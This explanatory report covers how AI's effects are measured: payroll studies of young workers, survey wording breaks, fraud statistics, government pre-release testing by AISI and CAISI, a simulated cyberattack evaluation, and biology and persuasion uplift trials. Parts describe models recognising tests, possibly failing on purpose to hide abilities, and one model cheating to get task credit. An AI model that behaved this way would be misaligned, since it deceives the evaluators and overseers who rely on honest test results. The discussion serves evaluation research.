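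To do the same for AI, researchers need an outcome counted before the technology spread, a way to tell who was exposed to it, and a starting date. Employment comes closest to meeting these requirements, because governments and payroll companies were counting jobs long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure, using an existing estimate of how much of each occupation's work a language model could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three.

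The less exposed jobs supply the expected number. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in November 2022, there would now be 110 if those jobs had kept pace, but there are only 89:

shortfall = 1 − (89 ÷ 110) ≈ 19%

The Stanford team takes the expected number from other workers over the same period, whereas a vaccine regulator takes it from earlier years. This makes the team's design closer to the before-after-control-impact comparison that ecologists use. The choice is sensible because hiring in the whole economy has slowed since 2022, and researchers using a background rate from earlier years would attribute all of that slowdown to AI.

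As with the clots, the effect is hard to see in the total. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, not far below the average of 6%, because workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Workers over 25 show no comparable gap. The gap among younger workers arose because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them lost or left their jobs.

The team has also changed its headline measure. It first reported a decline of 13%, then 16%, from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The 19% comes from the simpler calculation above, which would have given 15% in July 2025. By that calculation, the gap grew by 4 percentage points over the year. Comparing the headline figures of 13% and 19% would overstate the growth as 6 points.

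### What else could explain the gap

The exposure score is a proxy for what AI could do in an occupation and doesn't record whether any employer uses it. Anything else that affects the same occupations could therefore produce the same pattern. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes several other studies that use the same kind of proxy.

Remote work is one possible explanation for the fall in young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI. Firms may hire fewer beginners if they find it hard to train them at a distance, and AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to the payroll data and found that it changed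 their results much less. In a sample of firms followed since 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and by 15 after adjusting for remote work.

They suspect that the results differ because the data differ. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and judged seniority by a worker's role instead of age. Even in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as those of bank tellers, filing clerks and receptionists, young workers' employment grew more slowly where exposure to AI was higher. This is the best evidence that remote work is not the whole explanation.

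Google economists blamed higher interest rates instead, Fortune (2026) reports. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed the estimate. But that sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

Education is a more serious problem. When the team adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point fall shrank to 9 points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 20 points to a slight rise. The adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since language models are good at what people learn at college. Or it may correctly remove the effect of something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The payroll data cannot separate these possibilities.

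The two groups of jobs had also not moved in parallel before 2022. Relative to the least exposed jobs, the most exposed gained about 13 points during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. A researcher who took the peak as the baseline would attribute all 30 points to later events. The team argues that only about 17 need a new explanation, because by November 2022 the exposed jobs had already fallen back to their 2018–19 level. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of exposed young workers in the US and the UK beginning in 2022, but ChatGPT, released at the end of that November, can hardly explain a decline that began before then.

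National data show a much smaller gap. The American Community Survey, a large government household survey, put the gap between the most and least exposed young workers at 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error from a 5.5-point fall to a 1.1-point rise. The payroll data put it at 13.2 points over the same period. Sampling error in the survey is too small to explain the difference, so the payroll sample must differ in some way from the country as a whole. It contains more large firms and more exposed occupations. The result depends heavily on the database, as Li and colleagues found with medical records.

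The gap among young workers in these firms is real and has lasted too long to be a blip. We don't yet know how much of it AI caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal.

### A changed survey question

Researchers could rely less on exposure scores if they knew which firms used AI. The US Census Bureau has asked firms about this for several years in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and it then broadened the question to any business function. A bakery whose bookkeeper used a chatbot could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

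About 10% of firms said they used AI under the old wording of the question, and about 18% did under the new wording. A single line plotted through both sets of answers would show adoption rising by 80% almost immediately, although most of that increase probably came from the change in wording.

Statisticians can correct for such a break by asking both questions for a while and using the ratio between the answers to adjust the older figures. Here the ratio is about 1.8, so an earlier figure of 5% would become 9%. But this assumes that the ratio was the same in earlier years, which is doubtful if firms adopted AI for office work and production at different rates. The new question measures current adoption better, but the baseline comes from the old one. It's safer to compare growth within each series without trying to explain the gap between them.

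### Fraud and cyberattacks

Crime statistics have a worse problem, because many victims never report what happened. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, for example, counts complaints, so its total depends on how many victims report as well as on how many crimes occur. Suppose 100,000 frauds occur and victims report 10% of them, so police record 10,000. Criminals then use AI to commit 20% more. If victims still report 10%, police record 12,000, which correctly shows the 20% rise. If news about AI scams makes victims more alert and they report 12.5%, police record 15,000, an apparent rise of 50%. If scams become more convincing, so that fewer victims realize they were defrauded and only 8% of frauds are reported, police record 9,600, an apparent fall of 4%.

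Household surveys avoid much of this, because interviewers ask a random sample of people about crimes whether or not they told the police. The Crime Survey for England and Wales has asked about fraud since 2015, so it has several years of data from before ChatGPT. These data are probably the closest we have to a usable background rate for fraud, although a lot of shopping and banking moved online during the pandemic, in the middle of those years. The survey still misses victims who never noticed a fraud, and those who did notice can rarely tell whether the fraudster used AI.

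There are no equally good records of cyberattacks. Companies may hide breaches to protect their reputations, and they find some only months later. They also count attacks differently. A firm that counts every automated attempt its software blocks is mainly measuring its own software. The damage is very uneven, since one attack on a widely used program can cost more than thousands of small ones. Annual losses can therefore swing widely even if attackers have not changed their methods, so detecting a moderate effect of AI would take many years of data. New laws that require companies to report incidents will improve the records, but they will also raise the count when they take effect, so earlier and later figures won't be comparable.

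Investigators could use another type of crime as the control, instead of another place. AI should be more useful to a criminal who imitates a relative's voice on the phone than to one who steals bank cards from letterboxes. Suppose impersonation fraud rises by 40% while card theft rises by 10%. If both would have grown at the same rate without AI, impersonation fraud is about 27% higher than expected (1.4 ÷ 1.1). But some card thieves may switch to impersonation because AI has made it easier. That would reduce the rise in card theft, and the comparison would overstate AI's effect on impersonation fraud.

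Randomised trials can measure how much AI improves one person's ability to hack or deceive, but only monitoring after release can show how many people use it to do so.

### Monitoring after release

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) set out an early plan for such monitoring. It proposed that governments find out which industries build AI models into their products, what people do with those products, and what harm follows. Above all, it urged governments to link these records, so that they could trace a rise in some harm to a particular use and then find a remedy. It cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which combines doctors' reports with data on whole populations and can add a warning to a drug or withdraw it.

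Their list of data that governments could request includes the number of users, the volume of use by industry and region, the purpose of requests, and the extent to which applications let a model use tools such as a web browser. The regional figures would be especially useful for estimating effects. A vaccine regulator knows roughly how many people have had a dose, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how heavily people in a given city use the companies' models. With regional figures, researchers could check whether fraud or hiring changed more in places where use grew faster.

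Volunteers and researchers compile public databases of AI incidents, largely from public sources. These databases include the number of cases but not the number of people exposed, so a longer list may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that more journalists write about it.

Stein and colleagues recognise several obstacles. Users expect their conversations to stay private, and companies do not want competitors to see where their sales are growing. When people run a model with published weights on their own computers, no company sees that use. Monitoring paid for by an industry can also be poor unless the industry is given a reason to do it well, much as on the seabed. They suggest the UK's Office for National Statistics as one example to follow. It receives aggregated data from payment companies and can legally require businesses to answer its surveys.

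If AI companies supplied everything on the list, governments would know more about exposure but would still lack the background rates. Someone other than the companies has to have measured those before the products existed.

Since 2025 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has voluntarily published usage data in the Anthropic Economic Index, which estimates what share of Claude's use relates to each occupation's tasks. It also separates uses that replace a person's work from uses that assist it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where a larger share of use replaced work, and did not fall in the same way where a larger share assisted workers. Such usage data are better evidence about AI's effects than an exposure score based on what a model could do.

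It still covers only one company's users, and Claude itself sorts the conversations. The first release included only the consumer app, and later ones added use through other companies' software, so this instrument has changed too. The change made little difference to the Stanford team's result for young workers, which was much the same when the team repeated its analysis with the later releases.

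Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not would be even more direct. But firms choose whether to adopt, and those that do may already have been growing faster or planning to hire fewer junior workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider the approach promising but say that existing studies have not solved this problem.

In the meantime, they have published a set of AI Economic Indicators to track the employment gap, but no agency has to act if the gap reaches 20% or 30%. By contrast, EMA's 12 cases led to new warnings for doctors and patients. For the indicators to lead to action in the same way, governments would first have to decide which agency is responsible and what it could do. They could act sooner and more cheaply on their surveys by keeping the wording of questions on fraud and AI use the same from now on, since this year's answers are the baseline for any model released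 next year.

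## Government testing of AI models before release

Employment figures and usage records can show how an AI model affects society only after people have started using it. Governments can learn something sooner by testing the model itself, if its developer lets them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both do this regularly, though neither has a legal right to see a model before release.

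### How the British institute gets access

The British government founded AISI in 2023. The institute tests models from the leading developers under voluntary agreements, often before release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model, or that anyone will act if AISI and the developer disagree about safety.

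Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant testers access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell how many days testers had with a model or what they agreed to leave out of their report.

AISI's access depends on both the American government and the companies. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this had not happened with any earlier Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until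 American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, relaying Politico's reporting, quotes an unnamed official saying that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

The White House dropped the request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). When a journalist asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

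That month the government also promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will pay for more and better tests, but it cannot get AISI access to a model that a developer or the White House withholds.

### The American agreements and the 30-day window

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. MeriTalk reports that CAISI made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

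Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because safeguards may hide a model's ability to explain how to build a weapon, and somebody may later bypass them. Staff from other agencies can take part in the testing, and the agreements allow it to happen in classified settings.

President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, officials develop classified tests of cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the government must protect the developer's secrets. The order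 expressly creates no power to license models or require approval before release.

Officials completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still secret on 10 September. It was also still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing those models with foreign governments.

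Critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it more widely only after the administration agreed in July. The left-leaning Center for American Progress regards this as licensing in practice in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

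Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute, which is probably right about the order itself. But existing export-control law had already given the administration a way to take a model off the market, and after what happened in June, developers have good reason to agree to a test.

### What the governments publish

AISI publishes results for some of the models it tests. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By November the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear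 that the White House could now alter or suppress findings, while others think the centre might gain influence and money.

There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a 600-question chemistry test that Scale AI built with the centre. Scale's Max Fenkell explains that models learn the answers to widely distributed tests, so testers can trust a score only if the model has never seen the questions. But Taylor (2026), who set up the American centre and now runs an AI company, calls for public, standardised tests in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*.

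Governments could partly satisfy both by publishing the topics their tests cover but not the questions, as examination boards do. A contributor to Tech Policy Press similarly suggests that officials under the American framework could keep the tests classified but publish a threshold for capability or computing power, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

### Proposals to make testing compulsory

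In the US House of Representatives, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA each covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes, with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model.

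If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead. Under the Arctic treaty, by contrast, missed deadlines keep the fleets out. The bill would therefore protect the public only if the NSA had enough staff to finish on time.

In Britain, the Commons committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that a new regulator, separate from AISI, could demand independent checks of companies' safety claims and delay or ban deployment. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. The separation is sensible because engineers may speak more freely to scientists who cannot punish their employer.

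The British government still relies on persuasion. In early December 2026, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had asked AI companies to be transparent and had offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

### A simulated attack, step by step

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. This account draws on AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and, for the technical set-up, on *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

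1. The testers begin with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how. Here, an attacker has already gained access to a company's network and directs an AI model to take it over.
2. They turn the threat into a task. The model must steal data from a protected database, which means exploring the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing credentials and moving from one machine to another. The attack has 32 steps in nine milestones, so testers can see how far an unfinished attempt got.
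3. They elicit the model's ability, which means helping it perform as well as it can. In the standard set-up, a program lets the model reason, issue a command, read the result and continue. The model has a professional set of security tools and up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.
4. They set a human reference point. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. This is a judgement, not a measured time, and AISI did not run a human control group.
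5. They repeat the test, because a model makes different choices each time. Mythos Preview had ten attempts.
6. They report the results and the limits of the test. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

In May, the AI Security Institute reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The last column below gives the 95% interval for each model's true success rate.

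| Model | Attempts finished | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

### What ten attempts can establish

A single success shows that a model can finish the attack, unless it exploited a fault in the simulation. Ten attempts are too few to measure how often a model would succeed, or to show that the newer Mythos Preview is better at this task than the April version. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, at least six of those successes would come from the newer version about 18% of the time.

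The results on Cooling Tower, AISI's second simulated network, which focuses on industrial equipment, are better evidence of improvement. The April version of the model never finished it, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The April failure was hard to interpret, though, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack the equipment.

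Earlier models provide the baseline. Suppose Mythos Preview were no better than Opus 4.6, and three of their 20 attempts were bound to succeed. The chance that all three would fall among Mythos Preview's ten is:

(10 × 9 × 8) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 10.5%

This probability is too high to rule out luck. But AISI had also run five other models, for a total of 40 earlier attempts at the full budget, and none finished. Including those attempts brings the total to 50 and lowers the probability to about 0.6%. The average number of steps also suggests that the result was not luck.

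As with fish surveys, the comparison is fair only if the effort was the same. AISI gave its oldest models, such as GPT-4o, at most 10 million tokens, so it can compare the whole series only up to that limit. But a simulated network, unlike an ocean, does not change between tests, so AISI can retest an old model if the developer still provides it.

The tests also have to resemble real attacks. A criminal needs only one success, and a model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. On a real network, however, a failed attempt might alert the company's security staff. AISI's test network has no defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

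### Testers can underestimate a model

A model tested with too few tokens or poor tools will do worse than it would for a determined user. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so even that test did not measure the most it could do.

For a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens. It uses these tasks to estimate a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take human experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

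The fixed limit makes models comparable over time, but the same test cannot also show the most a model can do. A government should keep the limit when it wants to measure how fast AI is improving, and give a model the best tools available when it wants to know whether that model is dangerous, even if the result can't be compared with earlier ones. AISI sensibly does some of both kinds of testing.

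### Tests run out of hard tasks

Only six of AISI's shorter tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. If the six are a random sample of long tasks, a perfect score is consistent with a true success rate as low as 54%. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

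The research non-profit METR has had the same problem with software tasks. It fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths to estimate the length, or horizon, at which success falls to 50%. When a model passes nearly all the longest tasks, the curve has to extend beyond the data, and a few results can change the estimate greatly. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated by getting credit without doing the task as intended.

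The higher figure is about 24 times the lower, or more than four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, the scoring rule alone makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. That makes the estimate too imprecise to serve as a trigger.

Testers can write harder tasks, but calibrating them takes a lot of expert time. Timing three experts on one 270-hour task would take about 20 working weeks of their combined time. AISI is instead building networks with active defences, which should make the attacks both harder and more realistic.

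### Models may recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It might also hide an ability by failing on purpose. Marine scientists don't have this problem, because fish can't avoid a survey in order to influence the quota.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it, and one training run cannot show how common such recognition is. But testers may miss cases where a model recognises a test without showing it.

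If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testers will underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, testers will observe a rate of about 0.8%, close to the true rate. If it recognises 95%, they will observe 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. Even at 20.6%, the distortion could be serious if the tests it recognises are mostly those designed to tempt it into doing something harmful, which testers care about most.

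### Whether the tests reassure falsely

Supporters of government testing can argue that it provides the most direct evidence about an unreleased model. AISI watched Mythos Preview carry out an attack, so it did not have to rely on a forecast or Anthropic's account. It had also given OpenAI's models the same task, whereas the companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

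Opponents reply that the public may hear "the government tested it" and assume the government found it safe. Developers can decide which models to submit, so the missing results may be the worrying ones. Many tests check too little. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, told the Associated Press that a tester who only checks whether an AI agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake the agent made in the process. Results also go out of date quickly, as the newer Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower shows.

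Testers can answer Kapoor's objection with better tests, because they can read the full record of what a model did. Developers could still choose what to submit or change a model afterwards, so testers also need a right of access and must test repeatedly.

On balance, the tests are strong evidence of what a model can do but weak evidence of what it cannot or will not do. Governments should take a dangerous result seriously, but should not treat a test that finds no danger as sufficient grounds for release. At present, nobody is required to act even on a dangerous result. AISI cannot stop a release, and under the American order a model that crosses the NSA's threshold only becomes eligible for voluntary review.

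### What outside auditors would need to see

Model testing also leaves out the company that runs the model. Staff may use a dangerous model internally for months, or thieves may copy it, without any public release. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose auditing whole companies. Auditors would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

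Besides the finished model, government testers would need to see its internal workings, how the company trained it and divides its computing power, and records of safety decisions. They would also interview staff. Each source helps to check the others. For instance, training records could show whether the training data included the test questions, and computing records could reveal heavy internal use that nobody had mentioned.

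The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess particular systems | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, trust the company's statements less and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
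| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Companies have legitimate secrets, including information that would help someone steal a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors read the most sensitive documents on company premises under strict confidentiality agreements. The public would receive a shorter report than the company's board. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically if they stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model.

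Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, so they could benefit if audits became common. Their case for giving auditors deeper access is still sound, because a company that controls what auditors see can hide a problem without lying.

The American government is considering something similar. Scott Kupor, vice chair of Trump's new task force on AI, suggested in October 2026 that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

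The auditors' independence would depend partly on who chose and paid them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also want rules to stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. As with seabed surveys, governments could charge developers a fee and have a public body appoint the auditor. For now, the large developers can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them.

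## Controlled trials of what AI adds to human ability

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview had no human control group, so it could not show how much the model would add to what an attacker could already do with ordinary tools. A model that answers 90% of the questions in a chemistry test, for example, would add little for people who could answer 85% of them with a search engine, but a great deal for people who could answer only 20%.

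Researchers call this difference *uplift*:

uplift = success rate with the AI system − success rate with the tools people would otherwise use

The corresponding idea for harm is *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds to what exists without it. Both are differences, so a badly chosen comparison group distorts them as much as bad measurement of the AI system does.

The best way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the AI system. Because the two groups otherwise differ only by chance at the start, researchers don't need the assumption of parallel trends that ecologists make when they compare two sites.

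"Uplift" has other meanings too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research institute RAND counts any improvement in human performance as uplift, while AISI uses the word for help to people who want to do harm. OpenAI has used it for the gain from one version of a model to the next, a comparison that does not involve human performance.

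*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates a risk without language models, largely from historical records, and then estimates it with them. This does not work for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because those cannot happen without AI and so have no comparison group.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. It tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners do biology that has both medical and harmful uses. Models already did well on written biology tests, but that does not show that a beginner could do the work by hand.

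The team recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All of them had four hours of training in using language models. The team then randomly assigned 77 to have internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have internet access only. It blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, on the second group's devices and network. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which filter out dangerous requests.

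From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks, using harmless materials, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. Before the trial started, the team publicly registered its main outcome, which was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either.

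The team then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a finding.

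Participants with AI also got further before they stopped. When the team split the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

### How many people the trial needed

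The *power* of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For two groups with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation for 80% power at the 5% significance level is:

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The control group's rate was 6.6%, so a doubling would be 13.2%:

7.85 × [(0.066 × 0.934) + (0.132 × 0.868)] ÷ 0.066² ≈ 318

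Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial, with about 77 people in each group, had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To detect a doubling reliably, it needed about 250 people per group for the one-sided test they used, which checks only for help, or roughly 320 for a two-sided test, which also checks for harm.

The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference with 90% power. The specialists and experienced forecasters it surveyed were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than the pilot runs had suggested. To choose the right sample size, the team needed a good estimate of how often beginners succeed without AI, which nobody had measured on a large enough scale.

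*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims. That would raise the required sample size from about 320 people per group to about 540. The stricter level protects against false discoveries, but in a safety trial, missing a real danger is usually worse. Regulators would do better to look at the whole range of effects that fit the data than to ask whether a result is significant.

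### What the null result supports

The trial is fairly strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most beginners like these to finish the sequence in eight weeks. The 95% interval for the AI group's true completion rate runs from about 2% to 13%, far below the 40% that the planners expected.

The trial by Hong and colleagues does not rule out that AI helped. For the core sequence, the AI group's success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times the other group's. They conclude that the average uplift per task is probably modest, which is a fair reading of their best estimate. But a regulator would hardly call a success rate 2.6 times as high modest, and the data do not exclude it.

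The trial also provides little evidence about other users or later models. People with more practice might get more out of the same AI. But participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and having to do so would make a real project harder. The team warns against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a much larger effect in a trial done on computers. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). These tasks were also relevant to biosecurity but involved no manual work. Both results can be right, because a model can supply a correct answer more easily than manual skill. Models working alone often outperformed the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide.

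*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a small pilot and argues that statistical power and hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. It recommends a detailed description of how AI changes people's work, because regulators do not currently use these studies for a single yes-or-no decision. The 22 steps in Hong's trial show how useful such detail can be. But developers promise stronger safeguards when a model crosses certain thresholds, and they cannot tell from a description whether it has. Researchers can collect both descriptive and statistical evidence in the same trial.

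### Skilled people as the comparison

Beginners are the right comparison if the worry is that AI will let amateurs do what only experts could do before. Political campaigns can already hire professionals, so a comparison with those professionals is more useful for them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AISI funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

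In the first three experiments, volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The volunteers were not told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

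The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best tournament winners, canvassers and debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table gives the average shift in agreement, in points, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
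|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points in every comparison. Its lead over elite debaters was little more than half its lead over random people, so the claim that AI is "more persuasive than humans" means little without a description of the humans it was compared with.

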